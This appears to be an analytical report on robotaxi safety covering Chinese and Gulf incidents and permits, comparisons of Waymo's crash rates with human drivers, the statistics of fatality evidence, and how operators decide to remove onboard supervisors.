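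A Pony.ai car caught fire beside a road in Beijing in May 2025. The company said that no passengers were inside and that nobody was hurt. It is unclear whether an employee was on board during the drive. Such fires are usually caused by a fault in the vehicle, such as in the battery or wiring, so this one is little evidence of how well the ADS drives. But passengers in a driverless car would have to notice the smoke and get out without an employee's help.

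The most serious of these incidents for people outside the car happened in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, in December 2025. A robotaxi run by Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, struck two pedestrians and trapped one under the car. Both went to hospital. It is unclear whether a safety driver was on board or whether the ADS was driving, so the crash can't be assigned to either the supervised or the driverless record. It probably wouldn't have counted in a figure based on air-bag deployments either.

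In the largest incident, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan in March 2026. This counts as a failure of remote supervision. Local police said a systems fault was the likely cause, The Straits Times reported.

| Incident | Company | Supervisor on board? | Known harm | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, July 2024 | Apollo Go | Unclear | Slight contact with a pedestrian, according to Baidu | Pedestrian crossed against the light, according to Baidu |
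| Beijing, May 2025 | Pony.ai | Unclear | None, according to Pony.ai | None known |
| Chongqing, August 2025 | Apollo Go | Probably not | None; one passenger rescued | None known |
| Zhuzhou, December 2025 | Hello | Unclear | Two pedestrians in hospital | None known |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Apollo Go | No, in the driverless cars | Passengers stranded in traffic | Probable systems fault, according to police |

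This short list is almost no help in estimating how often Chinese robotaxis crash. Apollo Go has driven roughly 174 million miles without supervisors. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have had about 117 injury crashes over that distance, but only a few are publicly known. Either Apollo Go injures people far less often than Waymo does, or most of its injury crashes have not been made public.

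Baidu's own air-bag figure points to the second explanation. It implies that at least 16 crashes had set off an air bag by February 2026, and these would be hard to identify from press reports. A car at the bottom of a trench usually makes a more memorable video than a scooter rider with a broken wrist, and China has no public report that would record the rider's injury.

No independent study of crash rates in China's driverless services appears to exist, at least none comparable to the work of Teoh and colleagues. Their study needed a description of each crash, the driverless mileage in each city and police records of human crashes in the same places. For Apollo Go, researchers have only the driverless mileage, and only as a total for all cities. Studies of tests with safety drivers or of simulated driving could provide some evidence about the software, but not the missing crash rate.

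### Two freezes on permits

China's central authorities have paused new permits at least twice, according to The Straits Times, and only the second pause followed a technical failure. The first lasted from late 2024 to early 2025. Regulators imposed it to calm the public after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work, so a pause in permits is not always a judgement about safety.

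The second followed the Wuhan stoppage. In early April 2026, three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from the cities that had robotaxis or trials. They told local governments to fully review their own services and strengthen safety monitoring. During the freeze, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities.

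This account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. The ministries did not answer questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Baidu's shares still fell by 3.9% on the news, and those of its rivals fell by less, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

Only Apollo Go's service in Wuhan had to stop. Pony.ai's cars in four large cities and WeRide's Chinese services kept running. The authorities apparently thought the existing cars were safe enough to stay on the road during the reviews but did not think the industry should grow. The results of the city reviews are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found the same weakness in other companies' systems.

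San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that permits were available again by 23 July. Pony.ai later reported that newly licensed driverless cars had joined its service in Pudong, Shanghai. It had also obtained a licence for central Guangzhou in April, the month of the freeze. That licence may have come just before the freeze, or the freeze may have had exceptions.

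Apollo Go's distance gives some idea of how much the episode disrupted Baidu's service. Its cars added about 60 million kilometres to their total in a little over three months between November 2025 and February 2026, but only 34 million in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier totals are rounded, so the comparison is loose, but Apollo Go was clearly driving much less than in the previous winter, even though its rides in Shenzhen were growing fast.

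### How supervisors left the cars in the Gulf

Gulf authorities license each operator in stages. A company first drives with an employee on board, then obtains a permit to test without one, and then a permit to carry paying passengers. The dates below come from the companies.

| City and operator | Public rides with a supervisor | Driverless permit | Driverless public rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, WeRide and Uber | December 2024 | October 2025 | November 2025, on Yas Island |
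| Abu Dhabi, Apollo Go and AutoGo | – | By November 2025 | By February 2026, on Yas Island |
| Dubai, WeRide and Uber | December 2025 | February 2026, for trials | 31 March 2026 |
| Dubai, Apollo Go | – | January 2026, for tests | March 2026 |
| Riyadh, WeRide and Uber | Late 2025 | None known | None known |

WeRide has run robotaxis in Abu Dhabi since 2021. In 2023 it received a national licence to test and operate on public roads throughout the United Arab Emirates, but each emirate must still approve the service. The Integrated Transport Centre approved driverless operation in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. WeRide (2026) called this the first driverless permit issued by a city outside the United States. Baidu had been selling fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing since 2022, so the claim is true, if at all, only under a narrow definition of such a permit.

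Some robotaxis in Abu Dhabi still carried supervisors after the approval. When WeRide and Uber began service downtown on 12 February 2026, three months after driverless rides had started on Yas Island, every car in the new area had a specialist on board. The area included the Corniche and the roads around the Sheikh Zayed Grand Mosque. The expansion brought the service to about 70% of the city's core areas, though much of that was supervised. WeRide described the specialist as part of a phased approach towards driverless operation. A crash count for Abu Dhabi would therefore have to separate the districts to show anything about cars without supervisors.

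WeRide went from supervised rides to paid driverless rides in about four months in Dubai, compared with eleven in Abu Dhabi. It began carrying passengers in Dubai with a supervisor in December 2025, received a driverless trial permit in February and began charging for driverless rides on 31 March, according to its launch announcement (WeRide, 2026). The Roads and Transport Authority, which licenses the cars, may have given WeRide credit for its experience in Abu Dhabi. It may also have felt some pressure to move quickly, since Dubai wants a quarter of all journeys to be autonomous by 2030.

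The trial permit covered industrial zones, suburbs and a port, including Dubai Silicon Oasis, Ras Al Khor and Al Hamriya. The paid passenger service started outside these areas, in the coastal districts of Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim. WeRide planned to extend it gradually into the trial areas.

Apollo Go went driverless in Dubai in the first quarter of 2026, as Baidu had planned, with the same cars it uses in China. In Gulf News' *How safe are driverless cars in Dubai?*, a Baidu representative named Zhang said the company had changed only the software, to fit local traffic law and driving habits. For example, he said Baidu had retrained its system on local data to handle roundabouts, where the rules differ from those in China. He also cited the car's backup systems and tests in extreme heat. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how often the car errs at a Dubai roundabout, and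 the driving record that would show this is not public.

Robotaxis in Riyadh still carry a supervising employee, and no operator there is known to have received permission to run without one. WeRide and Uber said in February 2026 that they would put at least 1,200 robotaxis into Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, perhaps as soon as 2027.

It is unclear whether any Gulf service paused in 2026. When the Dubai service opened in March, a WeRide executive and an Uber executive both referred to "challenging times", and Uber's spoke of the whole region, but neither mentioned an interruption. A pause caused by events in the region would not be evidence that the cars drive unsafely.

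### No serious crash reported

No serious crash of a driverless robotaxi in Abu Dhabi or Dubai is widely known, but a fleet that drove no better than people could easily have the same record.

The operators' driverless distance in the Gulf is not public, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. WeRide had more than 200 robotaxis in the Middle East in February 2026. If 100 of them ran without supervisors from April to September and each covered 200 kilometres a day, they would have driven about 3.7 million kilometres (2.3 million miles) in total. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's American areas, human drivers would be expected to have 0.5 crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance, and the chance of none would be about 62%. Even a complete record with no serious crashes would therefore not show whether the robotaxis were safer than human drivers.

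Data on minor injuries would be much more informative. The same benchmark predicts between eight and nine injury crashes over that distance, so having none would be very unlikely by chance. But these crashes are the least likely to become public in the Gulf, because they seldom make the news and no authority there is known to publish them.

When records are open, it can take relatively little driving to detect a difference in safety between robotaxis and human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after about 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. A few hundred busy cars could cover that distance within a few months.

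Dubai would be an especially good place for such a comparison. WeRide and Apollo Go both carry passengers without supervisors in Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim and take bookings through Uber. Their cars face much the same roads, weather and traffic, whereas differences in these conditions make most comparisons between operators unreliable. If the Roads and Transport Authority published each company's crashes and driverless distance in those two districts, outsiders could compare the two systems almost directly.

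## How far can these records be compared with human driving?

Waymo is the only operator with a record detailed enough for a full comparison with human drivers. That comparison is still imperfect, because some mismatches make Waymo's cars look safer than they are and others make them look less safe.

### Crashes that people don't report

A robotaxi company has to report minor collisions that two private drivers might settle between themselves or ignore. Comparing its reports with police records therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the cars carry expensive sensors on the outside, so even a light knock can cost enough to make the crash reportable.

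NHTSA estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. To correct for this, researchers divide the number of police-recorded crashes by the share that people report. If 60% of property-damage crashes go unreported, 1,000 recorded crashes represent 2,500 in total. But Waymo cites the same NHTSA study elsewhere on its hub for a figure of 69.7%, which would raise the total to 3,300. The human rate for these crashes would therefore be about a third higher if the second figure is right.

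This uncertainty is a good reason to concentrate on injuries and air-bag deployments, as Waymo does. Waymo corrects only its any-injury benchmark, and even without the correction the reduction would be about 74%. The correction is a national estimate, although reporting habits may differ between cities, and Waymo's confidence intervals don't allow for error in it. For minor damage, the evidence from police records is inconclusive. When Kusano and colleagues compared all of Waymo's crashes with several human benchmarks in 2023, they found a significant reduction against some and no significant difference from others.

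Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by judging from each crash narrative whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They then checked the federal file for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably counted too many robotaxi crashes.

Their figures cast some doubt on that. They judged 577 crashes not reportable, and 16% of these is about 92. Adding the other two groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police may take more interest in a crash when one of the cars has no driver, so 180 could be too high. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its reduction in police-reportable crashes would fall from 68% to about 64%.

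### Compared with which drivers?

The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, some of them in old cars with poor brakes. It is the right measure for judging whether robotaxis improve on current traffic, but it doesn't show whether they drive as well as a careful person could. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and warn that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service "safe".

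The age of the human-driven cars makes little difference to the comparison, at least for insurance claims. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with newer human-driven vehicles, Waymo's advantage shrank by two percentage points.

Ride-hail drivers are a more natural comparison, because they do the same work as robotaxis. Public records can't supply their crash rate, according to *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) from UMTRI, a transport research institute at the University of Michigan. National crash files contain only what people report to the police, and mileage statistics lack the crash files' detail about streets. UMTRI worked with Cruise, General Motors and Virginia Tech to collect the data directly, using instruments in ride-hail drivers' cars to record crashes in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018.

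Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* summarises a study led by Carol Flannagan. The human ride-hail drivers in the study covered 5.6 million miles, mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and had 64.9 crashes per million miles. Most of the crashes were minor, but 66, or about 11.8 per million miles, carried a meaningful risk of injury by Cruise's definition.

Waymo's driverless cars crashed far less often than the ride-hail drivers, counting crashes of any severity. In Teoh and colleagues' cleaned data, they had 372 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Only 16 million of those miles were in San Francisco, but even if all 372 crashes had happened there, the rate would be 23 per million, about a third of the ride-hail drivers' rate.

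This comparison is only rough. The instruments may have recorded contacts too slight for a robotaxi company to report, and the human data are older. Cruise also had a commercial interest in finding a high human crash rate, and it developed the statistical model that combined the instruments' results. But nothing in the study suggests that Waymo's advantage would disappear if it were compared with people who drive for a living.

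It also shows how few city crashes reach police records. Teoh and colleagues found a police-reported crash rate of 2.4 per million miles in the San Francisco urban area; the ride-hail figure is about 27 times as high. The areas, years and drivers differ, but under-reporting and trivial contacts probably explain most of the gap.

An attentive driver is the hardest human benchmark to measure. Waymo built a computer model, called NIEON, of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. In 2022 it tested the model and its own software in reconstructed fatal crashes. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo ran the test itself on a small set of crashes, so the result is modest evidence that its software reacts at least as well as an attentive person.

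That result can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, an attentive driver would need to avoid more than four-fifths of the injury crashes in the human benchmark. The crash data can't rule out that a sober person who never looked away could do this.

### Night, weather and fast roads

Crash rates tend to be higher late at night, but Waymo's human benchmark uses annual averages. A service that runs all night probably does more of its driving in those hours than ordinary motorists do. If so, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

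Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does 40% of its driving in the dark and human drivers do 25%, that would roughly explain the difference. If both do 25%, Waymo's advantage is smaller at night. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they had no mileage by time of day for Waymo or human drivers.

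Better data may be coming. *High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks*, a study Waymo has published on its site, combines data on fatal crashes in 50 American urban areas with official mileage and GPS records, and examines how risk varies by road type and time.

Snow has little effect on the comparison, because Waymo's main cities get hardly any. Rain might make Waymo's record look slightly better than it should if the company takes its cars off the road before a storm while people still have to drive. Only two of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on a wet road, too few to show how well the cars handle rain.

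Speed is probably more important. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Slow collisions cause fewer severe injuries, so a benchmark that includes many fast suburban roads exaggerates Waymo's advantage in severe crashes. Waymo's own benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which removes some of this bias but may not remove all of it, since a robotaxi can take the quieter of two streets in the same small area.

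Neither Waymo's hub nor the insurers' study covers freeways, which account for 22% of police-reported human crashes in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo now drives on freeways in some cities and plans to report those miles separately once it has enough of them. *From stoplights to on ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for freeway driving. The human rate was 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta but only 0.7 in Phoenix.

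Freeway and surface-street miles need separate benchmarks. If a Phoenix fleet does half its driving on freeways, the right human rate is roughly the average of the freeway benchmark of 0.7 and Waymo's surface-street benchmark of 1.95, or about 1.3. Using 1.95 for all the miles would make the fleet look much safer than it is, even if its driving had not changed.

### Empty cars

Teoh and colleagues studied 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. In 31 of them the Waymo was empty, which left fewer people to get hurt. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo was occupied.

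If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as those of the occupied cars, Waymo's injury-crash rate would have been about 40% higher, and its reduction against human drivers would be about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that air bags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and its reduction in crashes with an air-bag deployment is similar, at 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

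### Who has checked the figures?

Waymo's staff wrote most of the studies of its safety, including those behind the hub. Several have passed peer review, and Waymo publishes its mileage, benchmark data and the identifiers of the federal crash reports it used, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. They could find an arithmetic error or a missing crash report this way, but not a false mileage figure.

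Teoh and colleagues' study is the most thorough outside check, but it too relied on Waymo for mileage data. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that no other major operator voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Tesla and Baidu occasionally give totals, but these are too coarse for this kind of study.

If Waymo's crash rate were no better than that of human drivers, it would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to show a 68% reduction. An overstatement that large should be visible in the mileage it reports to California's utilities regulator, which could penalise it for a false report.

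Teoh and Kidd wrote RAVE, a checklist for studies of this kind, with several Waymo employees and researchers from other institutions. They and Waymo may therefore share assumptions that an outsider would question, though this doesn't make their results unreliable. The insurers that fund their employer lose money if they underestimate a risk.

The official data on human driving also contain oddities. The mileage estimate for the San Francisco urban area rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting. Waymo's crash rate there in 2024 was 31% below the human rate based on the official estimate, but would have been 46% below it if human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level. The researchers found that such oddities made little difference to their overall result.

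Teoh and colleagues' data end in December 2024, and Waymo had driven more than five times as far by June 2026. No comparable outside study covers the newer miles. Teoh and colleagues say reading every crash narrative, as they did, will become impractical as fleets grow.

### A comparison that needs no mileage

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang asked whether certain types of crash make up a larger or smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones. He started with all the companies in the federal file. He used a language model to classify each crash from its narrative, using the categories in NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes.

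That sample ends in 2024, which left 828 robotaxi crashes to compare. The robotaxi file contains many more trivial crashes, so Jang used two filters to remove them. One kept only crashes with an injury, a tow or an air-bag deployment. The other kept only those the model classified as crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both filters and several other definitions.

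Two differences met this standard for driverless cars, when Jang counted both cars with no operator and cars with a remote one:

- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 23% to 46% of the share they have among human crashes.
- Single-vehicle crashes had 19% to 56% of their human share.

Jang also examined front-to-rear crashes. Robotaxis ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This method assumes that being hit from behind depends mostly on exposure. If robotaxis get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio understates how often they run into other vehicles.

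The result for single-vehicle crashes is more reliable than the result for which vehicle turned across the other's path, because other fields on the federal form can confirm that only one vehicle was involved. The model tended to assign too many crashes to the single-vehicle category, so the true share is probably even lower. The form can't confirm which vehicle turned, and one of Jang's checks on the turning result failed when he adjusted the human crashes to match the places where robotaxis drive.

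The mix of crash types does not give a crash rate. If one fleet has 100 crashes in a million miles, ten of them single-vehicle, and another has ten crashes in the same distance, one of them single-vehicle, the mix is identical but the first fleet crashes ten times as often. The single-vehicle share can also fall because other crashes increase. If other drivers start hitting a fleet from behind twice as often, its single-vehicle crashes become a smaller share of the total even though they are no rarer.

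The study also covers fewer companies than its design suggests. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes, or nearly all of them under a narrower definition. Without Waymo, the ratio for front-to-rear crashes is similar, but it could be anywhere from zero to 45 per 100. The study is therefore better evidence for Waymo's own breakdown of crashes than for how other companies' cars drive.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

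In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet must drive before its record on deaths is meaningful evidence of its safety. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, that chance must be no more than 5% when *r* is the human rate. The distance is therefore:

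*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet can cover that distance in about 70 weeks, and its total should have passed it in July 2026. But 275 million miles is enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers only if nobody has died, and Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least two fatal crashes.

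Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet must drive to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. After two fatal crashes, it must drive far enough that human drivers would have two or fewer only 5% of the time. Human drivers would average 6.3 fatal crashes over that distance, compared with 3.0 over the distance required of a fleet with none.

The rate of 1.09 also counts deaths, whereas Waymo's record counts vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' rate of one vehicle for every 45 million miles is a better match, and it roughly halves the distance:

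| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at one vehicle per 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, about four weeks of driving short of the distance in the last column for two fatal crashes. One more fatal crash would have added about four months to that gap. Waymo's cars may well have a much lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, but the evidence for this is far weaker than the evidence on injuries.

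Passing this test would only show that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at four million miles a week. A safer fleet would need longer because deaths would occur less often.

### Many versions of the software

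All these calculations assume that the fleet's risk stays the same, but Waymo changes its software regularly. In his paper on pricing insurance, Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk. Waymo's mid-2024 software did not carry the same risk as its mid-2023 software, so miles driven in one year are imperfect evidence about risk in the next.

If Waymo made a major change every six months, each version would drive about 100 million miles. Human drivers would average about 2.3 vehicles in fatal crashes over that distance, and would have none about 10% of the time. Even if one version had no fatal crashes, that would therefore not quite show that it was as safe as a human driver, and Waymo would have to start collecting evidence again for the next version.

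Waymo replies that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different software versions, and even different manufacturers. It tests each release before putting it on the road, and recent miles make up a growing share of its total. These points are reasonable if most releases are small improvements, but less reassuring if one release introduces a serious fault.

Injury crashes are common enough to reveal such a fault. At Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 per million miles, its fleet would have about 12 in a month. A software release that doubled the rate would raise that to about 23, which should alarm anyone looking at that month alone. But the average since 2020 would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles. Monthly figures for each software version would be much more useful to outsiders than another update of the overall average.

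The same problem applies to new cities. Even Waymo's four established cities have had too few crashes for Jang's insurance model to estimate each city's risk from its own record alone. The model gives that record a weight of between 12% and 46% and bases the rest of the estimate on experience elsewhere.

### Harm without a collision

Crash rates leave out the serious harm that a stopped robotaxi can do by blocking emergency crews. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in which Cruise and Waymo cars got in its crews' way. That August, it reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this and said that the ambulance had room to pass.

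Passengers can also get stuck. In late 2024 a Waymo in Arizona repeatedly circled a car park with a passenger inside who was trying to catch a flight. The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026 left passengers stranded in moving traffic, but an outage like that doesn't raise the crash rate if other drivers avoid the stopped cars.

Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Austin's school district counted at least 19 occasions in late 2025 when a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus. No child was hit, but Waymo recalled the software that December. In San Bruno, California, police saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not fine anyone because the car had no driver.

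Leaving out these events probably makes the comparison too favorable to robotaxis on blocked roads, since a person can usually move a car when a firefighter shouts. It may make the comparison too unfavorable on traffic violations, because human drivers constantly speed and seldom get caught. No one has a reliable human rate for either. Illegal passing of school buses is a promising first comparison, since cameras on some buses record every driver who does it.

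Robotaxis may also add to traffic. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Driving more miles creates more chances to crash, but this is unlikely to cancel out Waymo's lower crash rate. At a rate 82% below the benchmark, its cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human-driven cars they replaced before they caused more injury crashes. Congestion is a more realistic concern, and crash rates per mile don't measure it.

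### Whose safety record is it?

Waymo's rider-only miles include those on which a remote worker helped. Kusano and colleagues describe the service as having no human driver in the car or elsewhere. This is accurate in the sense that nobody steers the car remotely, but workers still respond to its requests for help.

Those answers can raise or lower the crash rate. If a worker wrongly tells a car that a lane is clear and the car hits something, the crash goes into Waymo's record. If a worker notices a hazard that the software has misinterpreted, the record improves, but the public data don't show why. Waymo's crash rate therefore measures the software and the remote staff together.

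Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that an independent audit found its programme in line with good industry practice. It is fair to include remote help when judging the safety record, since passengers get the software and the staff together. But the record can't show how safe the cars would be with fewer staff or none.

Federal crash reports could provide part of the answer. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the form state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. They also want it to separate remote driving from remote assistance, which the present form combines under one heading. Even with these changes, the reports would leave out the occasions when a remote worker's answer prevented a crash.

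## How is it decided that the onboard supervisor can go?

A company has to decide whether to remove the onboard supervisor before it has much of a crash record without one. Its supervised record leaves out the crashes the supervisor prevented. If a safety driver brakes in time to avoid hitting a cyclist, there is no crash to report. Disengagement reports don't show what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, so the company has to estimate that itself.

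### Simulating the crashes that supervisors prevented

Waymo published a detailed example in 2020, around the time it opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. They added 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. For each time an operator took over, Waymo worked out what the car would otherwise have done:

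1. It loaded the car's position, speed and sensor recordings into a simulation and let the software drive on for a few seconds. It used the version that had been running in the car that day.
2. It checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with another road user, who at first moved exactly as in the recording.
3. If they overlapped, it replaced the recorded movement with a model of how that person would have reacted to the simulated car.
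4. If they still touched, it estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

The third step matters because people react to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo slows down while the car behind repeats its recorded movements and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

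In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation produced no contact. The rest, together with the real contacts, came to 47:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideways contact, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stopped Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

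The operators prevented 27 of the 29 contacts altogether. The other two happened, but would have been worse if the operator had not taken over. Operators could do little about drivers who hit their cars from behind. But counting only the real contacts would have shown one crash between crossing or turning vehicles instead of 15. Five of the eight crashes severe enough to set off an air bag were simulated.

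These results depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Waymo's model gave each road user a single fixed response, but a distracted driver might have reacted later and an alert one sooner. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not swerve, so the simulated Waymo stopped in its lane and was hit at 29 mph. If the other driver had swerved, there might have been no crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the errors could go in either direction. The models are proprietary, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

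With operators on board, Waymo's 2019 cars had two real crashes that set off an air bag in any vehicle, or about 0.3 per million miles. Adding the five simulated crashes gives an estimate of about 1.1 per million miles for the same software without operators. Waymo's driverless cars have since had about 0.3 per million miles, similar to the 2019 cars with operators and much lower than the estimate for the 2019 software alone. Better software is the most likely explanation, but the simulations may have overestimated crashes, and most of the later miles were driven in other cities. Two crashes are also too few to give a precise rate with operators.

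Waymo's decision in 2020 had to rest mainly on prediction, because the 65,000 driverless miles were too few to show whether the cars were safe enough without a supervisor. Those miles included one crash, in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. At the combined rate of real and simulated contacts, a car would average about half a contact over that distance.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo described its methods for deciding whether the onboard supervisor can go in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria based on those methods. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies the same kind of review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

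| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | A risk target for each hazard |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do | A risk rating |
| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each design requirement | Whether each test passes |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | A benchmark driver, such as Waymo's model of an attentive one |
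| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated crashes and near-misses, by severity | An adjusted human crash rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Events close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the setting |
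| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury | Requirements for coverage and driving |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | A "very low" risk level and deadlines for fixing the rest |
| Field safety | New problems in cars already on the road | Whether they call for action, up to suspending the service |

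*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo tests the fourth criterion. Waymo builds a set of conflict scenarios for the intended operational design domain, runs the candidate software through them, and scores each run for whether the car crashes and how likely a serious injury is. The fifth criterion uses the kind of simulation that Schwall and colleagues described. The sixth matters more once the supervisor has gone, because nobody on board can drive a stranded car out of the way.

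Three groups inside Waymo make the decision. The owner of each method reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves or rejects it. The board also approves the targets before the review begins, so nobody should be able to relax them after seeing the results.

The board can approve a release with limits. It can cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles between cities, introduce the software gradually or exclude conditions such as dense fog. These limits reduce the harm if the prediction is wrong.

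Favarò and colleagues do not give the numerical targets in the paper. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some targets. Outsiders therefore know that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with a human benchmark, but not how far below the benchmark the rate must be. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failure rarely decides whether Waymo deploys, although Waymo says that one event has been enough to block a deployment.

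The people who check the process also work for Waymo. Separate staff write the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are useful, but they do not replace review by someone outside the company who can see the targets and the results.

Other developers also have trouble deciding how safe is safe enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. One participant described using structured safety arguments but said the acceptable level of safety still depended on ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

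### What other companies disclose

Tesla has mostly announced its steps without describing the tests behind them. When it began removing monitors in January 2026, Ashok Elluswamy said that "a few unsupervised vehicles" were mixed into the Austin fleet and that their share would grow, according to Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis*. He gave no crash rate or mileage to justify the change.

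IT之家 reported that even the evidence in August that Tesla's Austin service had become fully unsupervised came from an outsider, the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that monitors the fleet. The law also affects where Tesla keeps an employee on board. In January, Tesla's Texas ride-hailing permit allowed driverless cars, but the company lacked the permits needed to remove the driver in California.

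Zoox's own vehicle has no driver's seat, so the company also tests its software in converted SUVs with safety drivers. NHTSA's exemption for the Zoox vehicle covers design standards, not whether the software drives safely enough. In China, city authorities approve each stage of removing the supervisor, but their permits do not show what record satisfied them. Zoox and the main Chinese operators, like Waymo, are not known to have published a crash rate at which they remove the supervisor.

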